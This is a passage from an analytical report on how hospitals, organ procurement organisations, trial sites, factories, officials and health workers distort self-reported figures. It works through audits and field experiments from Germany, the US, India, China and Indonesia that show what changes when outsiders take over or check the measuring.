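Inspectors still found false values in 2024. For one lung patient at Münster, the hospital had reported a blood carbon dioxide pressure of 95 mmHg, but the blood test it relied on showed 74.29. The higher figure made the patient look sicker. The commission attributed the discrepancy to oversight or ignorance of the rules.

That may well be right. For a second Münster patient, the hospital had reported too low an oxygen requirement, which made the patient look healthier. Bad Oeynhausen had reported that a lung patient needed no breathing support when the patient was receiving it. Both errors put the patients at a disadvantage. Honest mistakes should favour some patients and disadvantage others, as these did. But three entries are little evidence, and a surgeon who falsified a single value at a small programme would probably have received the same verdict.

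### What a sample of 20 can miss

Berlin's heart centre carried out 111 transplants between 2019 and 2021, and inspectors looked at 20 of them. They found that the data sent to Eurotransplant matched the files. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 14 of the 111 records at a centre of this size were false, and that inspectors drew their 20 at random and recognised any false record they saw. They would miss the fraud only if all 20 came from the 97 accurate records. The chance that the first is accurate is 97 in 111, the chance that the next is also accurate is 96 in 110, and so on for 20 draws:

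97/111 × 96/110 × … × 78/92 ≈ 0.05

A centre that falsified one record in eight, or 14 records, would therefore escape detection about 5% of the time. With five false records, it would escape detection 36% of the time.

These odds make the inspections look more effective than they were, because finding one false value is seldom enough to raise suspicion of falsification. If inspectors treated a single discrepancy as a slip, as at Münster, and became suspicious only at the second, they would fail to suspect the centre with 14 false records 23% of the time.

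Sample sizes barely grow with the size of the programme. Inspectors examined 21 of Hannover's 234 liver transplants. If 14 of the 234 records were false, a sample that size would miss all of them about one time in four. At Heidelberg, inspectors examined 10 of 232 kidney transplants, and the chance of missing all 14 would be slightly over a half. Kidney programmes have given less cause for concern since the first audits, which is a reasonable argument for checking fewer of their files. But checking fewer files means that a kidney doctor who started falsifying records would run the smallest risk of discovery.

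Inspectors checked 914 files in total. How reassuring a clean sample of that size would be depends on whether false records were spread evenly across the country. If they were, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the share of false records at three divided by the sample size, or about one in 300, with 95% confidence. That would allow for about a dozen false records among the roughly 3,800 transplants in the programmes concerned.

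But in the first round, inspectors found falsification concentrated in a minority of programmes, as one would expect if it depends on particular doctors and their departments. The dozen false records could all belong to one hospital. If that hospital had done 111 transplants, only 20 of the 914 files would come from it. The other 894 would be clean whether or not anyone at that hospital was cheating, so checking them wouldn't improve the odds of catching it.

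Pooling does help show whether falsification is still widespread. If three falsifying centres each had a 5% chance of escaping detection, all three would escape about once in 8,000 times. The later audits could hardly have missed falsification on the scale of 2010–2012 unless doctors had become much better at hiding it, but they could have missed one or two falsifying programmes.

### Did the audits cause the decline?

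Verrel infers from the falling numbers that the audits had a preventive effect and made doctors more aware of why the rules matter. This is plausible, but Verrel took part in many of the audits. The figures also cannot establish it, because every centre came under the new regime and there are no unaudited hospitals to compare with.

The other reforms arrived at nearly the same time. Doctors had also seen a colleague put on trial and a transplant scandal on the front pages, which might have deterred them even without inspections. The associations of doctors and hospitals publicly opposed financial incentives for transplants. Since 2017 the guidelines have also allowed exceptions to the required six months of abstinence from alcohol, and the lung guidelines now spell out testing requirements that used to be disputed.

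How inspectors chose cases may also have exaggerated the decline. According to Verrel in 2013, inspectors in the liver audits selected patients with the help of a data analysis by Eurotransplant. If that analysis picked out suspicious cases, the first round would have found a higher share of violations than a random sample from the same hospitals.

The most troubling possibility is that some doctors learned to alter patient files to match the record. Inspectors in the first round found blacked-out and altered originals, but they could detect only alterations that left traces. Two weeks' notice is long enough to alter a chart. When Regensburg's liver programme could not produce its documents on 21 October 2024, the chair broke off the visit after four patients. The team returned two weeks later, examined 16 more and praised the centre's preparation. Nobody has suggested that staff altered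 anything in the meantime, and disorganisation is a much more likely explanation for the first visit. But an audit that gives a hospital two more weeks to assemble its files relies on the hospital not to falsify them, which is what the audit is supposed to check.

The confidential office could in principle learn of falsification that the files don't show, since a nurse may know that a patient never had dialysis. It had received about 100 submissions by November 2013, and it received 24 in the latest reporting year. In the commissions' press release, its head says most of these were questions about individual cases of organ donation and possible organ trafficking, and about living donation. That could mean there is less to report, or that fewer people think of reporting it.

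The criminal offence has had little visible effect. Verrel describes one investigation that ended with reference to it, the Essen case. Prosecutors closed that case under a provision that lets them drop proceedings in return for conditions such as a payment. The offence would also be hard to apply to a centre like Regensburg if what the centre told Eurotransplant was true.

The best evidence in the audits' favour comes from the heart centre in Hesse, the Kerckhoff clinic in Bad Nauheim. Inspectors objected to treatment given there between 2013 and 2015, after the scandal, the press coverage and the first audits elsewhere, so publicity had evidently not been enough. When they returned to examine all 12 of its heart transplants from 2019 to 2021, they had no complaints and praised its documentation. Rostock also improved, from 48 departures among 35 liver patients to 13 among 19, although much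 of the later period had passed before the inspectors' first visit in September 2023. Both programmes were small enough for inspectors to check every transplant, so sampling luck can't explain the better results.

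## How do providers distort the outcomes they report about themselves?

The German auditors checked what doctors had reported about patients before a transplant. Regulators also judge hospitals and other providers by what happens after treatment, and providers usually report those results themselves too. Most of the results are rates, such as the share of patients still alive a year after surgery, where the numerator is the number of survivors and the denominator is the number of patients treated. A statistician may then adjust the rate for how sick the patients were. A provider can improve its result by changing any of these parts or by reporting a different outcome, often without writing anything false.

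### Keeping a patient alive until the deadline

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which the US government funds, publishes reports on transplant centres twice a year. In 2007 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public insurance programmes, set standards based on the results in these reports. If a centre's one-year survival rate fell too far below what CMS expected for its patients, CMS could audit the centre and stop paying for its transplants. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported in 2019 that more than 20 programmes had lost Medicare funding in the previous decade, and that most of them shut down.

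Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey performed 38 heart transplants in 2018, and six patients died within a year. Its one-year survival rate was 84.2%, compared with 91.5% nationally. A seventh death would have lowered it to 81.6%. The transplant team feared that the seventh would be Darryl Young, a 61-year-old Navy veteran who had not woken up since his operation on 21 September that year.

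ProPublica obtained recordings of the team's meetings. In April 2019, the director of the heart and lung transplant programmes said, "Need to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum," referring to the date of the next registry report. The director also cautioned staff against offering the family palliative care before September, when a full year would have passed. Young's sister, who was responsible for his care decisions, said nobody at the hospital consulted her about his future treatment until late July. Young was still alive on the anniversary. Becker's ASC's *Newark Beth Israel Medical Center, cardiologist accused of negligence* reports that he died in 2022 and that his sister is suing the hospital and a cardiologist.

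The hospital said that excerpts from long and complex medical discussions could distort their intent, which is a reasonable caution about recordings. But ProPublica also saw another heart patient's medical record, which stated that he would stay in hospital "to hit his one year anniversary". He was well enough to hope to go home for a holiday weekend, and three people familiar with his case said there was no medical reason to keep him.

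The resulting survival rate was accurate, because Young was alive after one year. As with the balloon pumps that raised heart patients' priority, the distortion was in the treatment. A regulator could look for this kind of distortion by checking whether deaths cluster just after day 365, although a single programme has too few deaths for a cluster to stand out.

Small patient numbers also strengthen the temptation to distort results. Even if each of Newark's 38 patients had the national 91.5% chance of surviving, six or more would die in about one year in ten, and seven or more in about one year in 25. Nobody had established why the hospital's results dipped in 2018, so the team may have been protecting its programme partly against bad luck.

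### Turning patients away

A centre can also protect its survival rate by avoiding patients and organs that might lower it. ProPublica reports that some centres have refused patients they considered too sick, or organs they considered imperfect. A death can hurt a centre's standing much more than another successful operation helps it. The registry adjusts for risk, but Anagnostides and colleagues doubt that it adjusts enough to make difficult cases worth taking.

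Regulators can see which patients a transplant centre removes from its waiting list, but not which ones it never adds. Among US adult heart transplant candidates from 2010 to 2024, Anagnostides and colleagues found that about 20% left the list for reasons other than a transplant or death. Centres judged more than a third of these patients too sick and filed nearly a third under "Other". Removing a dying patient prevents the death from counting against the centre, but it can also be the right decision, because a heart given to someone who cannot survive surgery is wasted. When a centre files a removal under "Other", outsiders have no stated reason to check.

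The timing of operations is weaker evidence. The registry's reporting windows close in April and October. Anagnostides and colleagues found that centres accepted more hearts and performed more transplants in May, which could mean they were postponing risky operations until a new window opened. The increase was statistically significant but small, and the researchers acknowledge that staffing or clinical factors could explain it. Gaming would also be likely to cause a rise after the October deadline, but they single out only the spring one.

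In late 2019 CMS stopped requiring centres to submit outcome data to keep their Medicare payments. But the registry continued to publish survival rates, and a centre can still lose its insurance contracts after a poor evaluation.

### Counting the donors who might have been

When a patient dies in a US hospital in circumstances that allow donation, the local organ procurement organisation approaches the family, arranges the recovery of the organs and offers them to transplant centres. Each organisation is the only one in its territory, so patients and hospitals can't switch to another if it performs badly.

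CMS long judged these organisations partly by the share of "eligible deaths" that led to donation. Roughly, a death was eligible if the patient was under an age limit, doctors had declared them brain-dead, and they had no disqualifying disease. The organisations counted these deaths themselves. Suppose one of them had 100 donors and 150 eligible deaths, a rate of 67%. If it reclassified 25 of the deaths as ineligible, its rate would rise to 80% with no extra donors. A low count could also come from a strict reading of the definition, or from staff who failed to follow up hospital referrals, in which case the organisation would look better because it had missed potential donors.

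A 2019 executive order told the health secretary to find measures that were "more transparent, reliable, and enforceable", according to the background to a later proposal in the Federal Register. CMS responded in December 2020 with a rule that took the denominator from death certificates. The denominator is the number of people aged 75 or younger who died in hospital in the procurement organisation's territory from a cause consistent with donation, such as a stroke or an injury. Doctors, medical examiners and coroners certify the causes of death, and a federal statistics agency compiles them. The procurement organisation has no part in either step.

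The rule uses this denominator for two rates, one for donors and one for organs transplanted. Organisations near the top of the national range on both rates go into Tier 1 and keep their territories. Others at or above the median on both rates go into Tier 2 and must compete for theirs. Those below the median on either rate go into Tier 3 and lose their certification.

An organisation with few donors could no longer earn a good score by reporting few eligible deaths. In a January fact sheet, CMS (2026) states that its reforms have since doubled the number of high-performing organisations and cut the number of underperformers by more than half. This is possible because the thresholds are based on an earlier year's results, so every organisation can improve against them. But CMS is assessing its own policy, and more organisations in the top tier need not mean that donation has improved equally,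 because the organisations still influence the numerator of their scores.

One way organ recovery organisations distort their reported outcomes is by recovering pancreases for research, which can raise their donation rates without anyone receiving a transplant. The 2020 rule counts someone as a donor even if the only organ recovered was a pancreas for research, because a 2004 law on islet cell transplants, a treatment for diabetes, required it. The number of pancreases recovered for research then climbed steeply, though some of them no doubt went to useful studies.

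Closer monitoring also seems to have changed how the organisations place organs. They are supposed to offer each organ to patients in order of priority, but may skip the order if the organ would otherwise go to waste. Anagnostides and colleagues cite figures in which the share of kidneys allocated out of sequence rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023. They attribute the increase to scrutiny of wasted organs, since an organisation can place an organ faster by going straight to a willing hospital. Yet the number of discarded organs also rose, which makes it doubtful that the practice was saving organs. After federal officials began scrutinising out-of-sequence allocation in 2025, its rate across all organs fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026.

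### Objections to the new measure

Critics of the 2020 measure point out that death certificates are often imprecise about the cause of death and don't record whether the patient was on a ventilator, which is nearly always necessary for organ donation. Two territories with equal numbers of stroke deaths may therefore have had quite different numbers of possible donors. The transplant rate also depends on surgeons, who may refuse organs for the reasons described above.

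These weaknesses are real, but unlike the old measure's weakness, they can't be exploited by an organisation to improve its score, because it doesn't write the certificates. Errors on the certificates do the most damage when they vary between regions, because a good organisation could then lose its territory through another profession's mistakes. A ventilator count from hospital records would be more accurate, and it would still be independent if the hospitals supplied it directly.

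In 2000, Congress rejected CMS's reliance on limited outcome measures and told the agency to use process measures and several outcome measures, according to the law firm King & Spalding's summary, *CMS Proposes Revised Conditions for Coverage for Organ Procurement Organizations*. In November 2026, the organisations' trade association submitted three more measures for national endorsement (Association of Organ Procurement Organizations, *Organ Procurement Organizations Submit Three New Performance Measures for National Endorsement*, 2026). A measure designed by the people it judges can still be sound, but its value would depend heavily on who supplies the data.

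CMS proposed revisions to the rule in January 2026. In March, CMS (2026) expected to issue the final rule late in the year and to act on Tier 2 and Tier 3 organisations once that rule took effect. The organisations' current agreements expire in January 2027, though CMS can extend them. Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reported on 6 October that a Florida judge had allowed a new federal rule meant to remove poor performers to go ahead.

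In August the health department moved to decertify Network for Hope, an organ procurement group that serves parts of Kentucky, Indiana, Ohio and West Virginia. The department cited patient safety failures, according to *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures* (Mukherjee, 2026). The two rates would not have revealed those failures, because they measure only how many donors and organs an organisation obtains.

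### Sicker patients on paper

New York State began collecting data on heart bypass operations in 1989 and published hospitals' death rates from late 1990. Surgeons who take the sickest patients will lose more of them, so the state adjusted each rate for risk:

Risk-adjusted death rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state average

A statistical model calculates expected deaths from the risk factors that the hospital records for each patient, such as age, heart failure and lung disease. Suppose 4 of a surgeon's 100 patients die, the expected number of deaths is 3 and the state average is 3%. The surgeon's adjusted rate is 4%. If the surgeon's team records lung disease in enough additional patients to raise expected deaths to 4, the adjusted rate falls to 3%, even though the same number of patients died.

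Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the share of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% in 1989 to 17.4% in 1991. The share recorded as having heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. The patients' actual health is very unlikely to have changed that much in two years.

The effect on the published results was large. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reports that the actual death rate fell from 3.52% in 1989 to 2.78% in 1992, a drop of about a fifth. The risk-adjusted rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45%, or about two fifths. If both sets of figures are right, the expected death rate must have risen by about a third. Roughly half of the reported improvement therefore depends on the claim that patients had become sicker.

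Either inflated coding or better coding could produce this pattern. Before 1989 a surgeon had little reason to note mild lung disease on a form. Once the form affected a published ranking, a conscientious hospital would fill it in properly, and the recorded prevalence would rise just as if the hospital were exaggerating. Honest coding could even overstate the improvement. If hospitals had left out real risk factors in 1989, the model would have predicted too few deaths that year, making the 1989 results look worse than they were.

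New York's health department checks samples of the forms against patients' charts, which helps in clear cases. An auditor can reject a diagnosis of kidney failure if the laboratory results are normal. The check helps less when a condition has a vague boundary, because the same doctors write both the chart and the form, and a surgeon who records a slight wheeze as "lung disease" may believe the diagnosis is correct.

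Better evidence comes from data that surgeons did not write for the report card. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) measured how ill older bypass patients were by what hospitals had spent on them in the year before surgery. By that measure, patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which both published report cards, became healthier relative to those in other states. This suggests that surgeons were avoiding sicker patients while recording more risk factors for the ones they accepted. But past spending is a crude measure of illness and can't show whether any particular diagnosis was false.

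Some of the improvement may still have been real. Peterson and colleagues (1998) compared unadjusted death rates among older bypass patients, which coding cannot change. The rate fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, against 19% nationally. They also found no sign that patients were losing access to surgery in the state, though Dranove and colleagues later inferred that they were. The disagreement matters because unadjusted rates also fall when surgeons turn away the sickest patients.

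### Changing the outcome after the trial

Researchers running a clinical trial are supposed to register in advance which outcomes they will measure. Otherwise they can measure many and report only the ones that look good. If a drug does nothing and they test 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect.

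The COMPare project at Oxford (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the outcomes reported in 67 published trials with those planned in each trial's protocol or registry entry. The sample was every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. On average, trials correctly reported 76% of their main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added 5.4 new outcomes without declaring them as new. The team judged that 58 of the trials needed a correction and wrote to the journals about each one.

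The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published every letter they received and *The Lancet* published most, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The editors of *Annals* warned readers against relying on COMPare's assessments. They argued that registry entries can be vague or out of date, and that an outcome chosen in advance sometimes turns out to be poor, so reviewers may rightly ask for another.

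COMPare's complaint was that researchers had not disclosed changes to their outcomes, and the editors' argument does not address this. The reporting guidelines that all five journals endorse allow researchers to change an outcome if they disclose and explain the change. A reader who doesn't know about a change can't judge whether it was justified. The editors are right that a changed outcome does not prove that an individual trial was biased, and COMPare did not show that the changes usually favoured the drug.

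### Inventing the patients

Unlike outcome switching, inventing data involves no real measurements, and readers can't detect it by comparing the registry entry with the article. In November 2026, a Florida doctor and several research-centre employees were convicted of falsifying trial data (Weaver, 2026, *Florida doctor, staff members convicted of falsifying clinical trials*). This appears to be the case described in the Justice Department's June announcement, *Doctor and Staff Charged with Falsifying Data in Clinical Drug Trials*, which concerns a doctor and three coordinators at Pines Care Research Center, near Miami.

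According to the charges, the group had been fabricating data since at least 2019. They allegedly used the identity documents of people who had never taken part in a trial, then created records showing that these people had taken the drug and undergone tests. The false results went into the databases that drug developers use to evaluate new treatments.

Comparing registered and published outcomes would not expose such a trial, and the people who invented the results could forge the clinic's files to match. An inspector would need to get evidence from outside the clinic, for example by contacting the supposed participants or testing their blood for the drug.

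There had been a similar scheme in the area before. A jury convicted the president and an employee of AMB Research Center, a Miami clinic, of wire fraud. According to the FDA, which regulates US drugs, they were sentenced to 71 and 46 months in prison. The president had also made a false statement to an FDA investigator, so questioning the clinic was not a reliable check.

### Which part of the figure failed

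| Part | Case | How the provider could improve the figure | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator | One-year survival | Prolong treatment until the anniversary | Reasons for treatment in the chart, and deaths soon after day 365 |
| Numerator | Organ donors under the 2020 rule | Recover a pancreas for research alone | A separate count of donors whose organs reached a patient |
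| Denominator | Transplant centres | Refuse or remove risky patients | Outcomes for the patients they turned away |
| Denominator | Organ donors before the 2020 rule | Count fewer deaths as eligible | Death certificates |
| Risk adjustment | New York bypass surgery | Record more risk factors | Charts, and health data from before the operation |
| Choice of outcome | Trials checked by COMPare | Drop planned outcomes or add new ones | The plan registered before the trial |

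The Florida fraud doesn't belong in any of these rows because the measurements behind the figure were false. It is the only case here that clearly requires falsification. An undercount of eligible deaths or an exaggerated diagnosis may be a lie, but it can just as easily be a generous reading of a loose definition.

The procurement rule is the only reform here that took an important count away from the provider altogether. It removed one way to get a better score, and the organisations then shifted their efforts to parts of the system they still controlled. It is difficult to say how much more accurate the figures became because, as with the German audits, there was no comparison group. Randomised field experiments with outside measurers avoid this problem.

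## What happens to the numbers when someone else measures?

In five studies from India, China and Indonesia, an outsider took over the measuring or began to check it, while the people being judged kept the same job. In four of the studies, the factories, villages, schools or health centres that got the new arrangement were chosen at random, and the rest served as the comparison group. The Chinese study compares air-quality reports from the same cities before and after the change, with satellite data as a second measurement.

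### Auditors whom the factory hires

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, samples the waste water and boiler fumes, and reports to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original 1996 rules, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But auditors known to be lenient could still expect more business. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping samples.

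Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed these terms for two years at about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. A second measurement of this kind, by another party, is called a back-check.
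- In the second year, auditors whose readings came close to the back-checks earned more than those whose readings did not.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories that still hired their own auditors, which showed how inaccurate ordinary audits were.

For particles in boiler fumes, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working on the old terms reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit, compared with 7% over the limit in the auditors' reports. If the auditors' readings had clustered there because factories were spending as little as possible on filters, the back-checks should have clustered there too. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Nobody had a reason to hide good results, so the auditors had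 probably written down a safe figure without measuring anything.

Across all pollutants, auditors on the old terms falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new terms cut this by about 80%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors on the new terms placed 39% of factories just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The best evidence that the terms themselves caused the false reports comes from audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the factory had not hired it. Honest firms replacing dishonest ones can't explain that difference. Financial auditors and credit rating agencies commonly work on the old terms, as would any auditor that an AI company picks and pays to inspect it.

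The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues doubt that any would have done much alone. An auditor with higher pay and no back-checks could take the money and report as before, and one who faced back-checks but still depended on the factory for next year's contract would still profit from being lenient. They have some evidence on the bonus for accuracy, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, but something else may have changed at that time too.

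Factories under the new terms also polluted less than the others, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) For one common measure of organic waste in water, 0.21 standard deviations is about 43 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit is 30. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 50% over it.

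The emissions result is less certain than the one on false reports. It depends partly on a few extremely high readings in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, since the factories had a history of violations. They also caution that the gains might shrink over time if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors. The regulator reformed its audit system in January 2015, and 3ie, a funder of the study, lists this reform as part of the study's influence on policy.

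### Readings that bypass the local office

In China, local officials' promotions depended partly on meeting targets from the central government, and cleaner air became one of them. Local environmental bureaus collected the air pollution readings and passed them on, and nobody validated them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number.

Between 2012 and 2014 the central government connected monitoring stations to a network that sent their readings to it in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) covers 654 stations in 123 cities with data from before and after the switch, and focuses on PM10, particles no more than ten micrometres across. The instruments and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so the reform mainly protected the step between the instrument's reading and the record. Software could now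 also raise an alert when neighbouring stations reported conflicting readings.

The researchers compared reports from just before and just after each city's switch, reasoning that the air itself would not change overnight. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35% of the average after automation. Satellite measurements of how much sunlight particles block showed no jump. The satellite comparison is monthly, so it is coarser than the station data, but monitors at US consulates in five Chinese cities didn't show a significant jump either. In the published article, Greenstone and colleagues (2022) call the increase in reported PM10 "immediate and lasting".

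Readings for other pollutants are further evidence that officials were responding to incentives. PM10 determined a city's score on the official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials had little to gain from understating anything else. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6% after the switch, and sulphur dioxide showed no significant change. If the new system had inflated every reading, all three should have risen sharply.

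The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), a summary of the published article, fairly describes the manipulation as widespread, but cities differed a great deal. Of the 74 cities with good enough data to assess individually, 33 had a statistically significant jump, and in 12 the estimated jump was over 75 micrograms. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air were more likely to have under-reported.

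The main weakness of the study is that cities could switch before their deadline, and half of those in the first wave did. Officials who had underreported pollution might have chosen a season when the air was improving, which would have made the jump look smaller. Among the 84 cities that waited for the deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, so strategic timing probably made the overall estimate too low. In another 49 cities, PM10 reports stopped for more than two months before the switch while staff installed new equipment. Leaving these cities out did not change the main result.

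The increase persisted for at least a year in the cities where the researchers could track it. Later figures are also reassuring. Greenstone, He and colleagues report in *China's War on Pollution* that the new network showed fine particles falling by about 40% nationally in the five years after 2013, and that satellites showed similar declines. But agreement on a national trend can't rule out cheating in a particular city. Automation also doesn't stop people from tampering with the air around a monitor. The Chinese press has reported cases of people spraying water in front of one, which would make it accurately record unusually clean air.

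### Village roads and certain audits

In the Indonesian experiment, the agents still kept their own accounts, but someone was certain to check those accounts. A national programme gave villages grants of about US$8,800, mostly to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel. An elected village team bought the materials, hired the workers and reported how it had spent the money. A dishonest team could bill for rock that never arrived, or charge wages for work neighbours had done for free.

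In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) followed 608 villages that were about to build such roads. The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4% of projects. Olken chose 283 of the villages at random, and officials there learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a village meeting.

To find out what each road had actually cost, engineers dug ten square holes at random points along it and measured the layers. Other surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their pay. Villagers did not know about the engineering survey until the engineers arrived. Even honest construction loses some material, for instance when sand blows off a truck, so Olken also built four short test roads to estimate normal losses.

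In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, about 28% of the reported spending on roads was missing. Where an audit was certain, about 19% was missing. Olken puts the effect at roughly eight percentage points, but the simplest comparison for roads alone narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one alternative calculation gives a reduction of only five points. The evidence is stronger when the culverts and retaining walls that went with the roads are included. The 28% figure is uncertain too, because it depends on how well the test roads captured normal losses.

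Overstated quantities accounted for almost all of the missing money. Reported prices matched what local suppliers charged, whether or not the village expected an audit. The village teams falsified the part of the record that their neighbours would have found hardest to check, since anyone can ask a supplier what gravel costs, but finding out how much is under a road requires digging.

The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to produce the effect. Most of the audited villages were audited only after the engineers had finished measuring, and the effect there was no smaller than in villages that were also audited during construction. Teams also appear to have responded by putting more into the road rather than by tidying their accounts, although this result is not statistically significant.

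Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing where an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly paperwork problems, such as badly kept ledgers or missing receipts, which are embarrassing but do not prove theft. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit. The auditors did not look at family ties, so the jobs may have been a substitute for money that had become riskier to take. Officials might also have hired people they trusted because they wanted a better road.

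Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the spending by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This made little difference on average. But Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) later built on the same experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that encouraging villagers to take part substantially reduced missing spending where there was no special audit, but had no effect where there was one. They argue that a credible official audit can discourage citizens from checking for themselves. If so, two checks together may catch less than the sum of what each would catch alone.

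### Cameras for teachers, time stamps for nurses

Seva Mandir, a non-profit organisation in Udaipur district, India, runs small village schools with one teacher each. When the teacher is absent, the school is closed. In 2003 the organisation gave cameras to the teachers at 57 randomly chosen schools, while 56 others carried on as before. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped each photograph with a date and time that teachers could not alter. A day counted only if the two photographs were taken at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

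The photographs determined the pay of teachers with cameras, who received 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' work and 50 more for each further day. The other teachers received a flat 1,000 rupees a month. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, measured attendance through monthly surprise visits by a separate team, which did not share its findings with Seva Mandir. Over 30 months, teachers with cameras were absent 21% of the time and the others 42%. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests.

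The surprise visits also checked the camera records. The two agreed on 80% of the 1,337 days that had both. Most of the mismatches counted against the teacher, because the school was open but the photographs did not meet the rules. In only 4% of cases, a teacher had taken valid photographs at the start and end of the day but was away in between.

The experiment changed pay and monitoring together, so it does not directly show what cameras would achieve without the financial incentive. The pay formula does provide some indirect evidence. Towards the end of a month, some teachers had missed so many days that they could no longer earn anything extra. The camera was still recording them, but they were noticeably more likely to come to work once a new month began and attendance paid again. Duflo and colleagues conclude from a statistical model that the financial incentive can account for the whole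 difference between the two groups.

Seva Mandir then tried something similar with government nurses in the same district. The nurses staffed small rural health centres and were supposed to stamp a register three times a day with a machine that recorded the time. Seva Mandir ran the machines and calculated absences, while the district health administration set and applied the penalties. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each recorded absence, and would be suspended after a second such month. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes two versions. In 33 of 72 centres with a single nurse, Seva Mandir monitored that nurse on Mondays. In 16 of 28 centres with two nurses, it monitored the more recently hired one on three days a week.

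At first the scheme worked well. During surprise visits between May and October 2006, 59% of the monitored single nurses were present on Mondays, compared with 30% of the others. Adjusted for the day of the week, the gain was 28 percentage points. From November to June the gain was close to zero, with 43% present in both groups, and by July 2007 the monitored nurses were slightly less likely to be at work than the others. The newer nurses in the two-nurse centres kept their gain for longer, but it too had disappeared by the end.

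The early estimate of a 28-point gain is imprecise. There were few visits to the comparison centres and none before September, and the standard error is about 15 points, so the true gain could have been much smaller. The later collapse is harder to doubt, because it also appears in the scheme's own records, where the explanations for missing stamps changed.

### Who can excuse a bad result

As nurses stamped the register less often, the numbers of "exempt days" and days lost to "machine problems" grew, but recorded absences did not. Nurses could claim exempt days for meetings or field work. Supervisors at the local health centre were meant to verify these claims, and exempt days counted as days present. Suppose a nurse misses three of four monitored Mondays, or 75%, which is well above the threshold for a pay cut. If the supervisor accepts two of the absences as exempt, the record wrongly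 shows one absence in four and the nurse keeps full pay, even though every time stamp is accurate.

Banerjee and colleagues could not establish whether nurses were inventing field work or supervisors were assigning it, because they could not get the supervisors' lists of exempt days. They did find that the growth was in activities such as surveys and immunisation work, where nobody could confirm that the nurse had gone. Official meetings had not become more frequent. Some machines also looked as if someone had thrown them against a wall. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until a replacement arrived, and it could not be delivered if the nurse was never at the centre.

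| Setting | Who measured or checked under the new arrangement | Who could excuse a bad result | How long the gain lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories in Gujarat | Auditors with no financial tie to the factory, and colleges that repeated a fifth of their readings | The regulator, when it decided on penalties | At least two years, the length of the experiment |
| Air quality in China | The existing instruments, which reported directly to the central government | The central government | At least a year |
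| Roads in Indonesia | The government audit agency | Project officials and the village meeting | Known only for a single project |
| Teachers in Udaipur | The teachers' employer, using cameras | The employer | At least four years, though the gap narrowed |
| Nurses in Udaipur | An outside organisation, using time stamps | The nurses' own supervisors | Gone within 16 months |

The nurses' attendance was measured more independently than the teachers'. An outside organisation with no reason to flatter the nurses collected their data, whereas Seva Mandir both employed the teachers and measured their attendance. Yet the gain in the schools lasted. After four years, 72% of teachers with cameras were present, compared with 61% of the others. The most obvious difference between the schemes is who handled the excuses. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*,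 a summary from the research network behind the study, concludes that such schemes quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over how to apply them.

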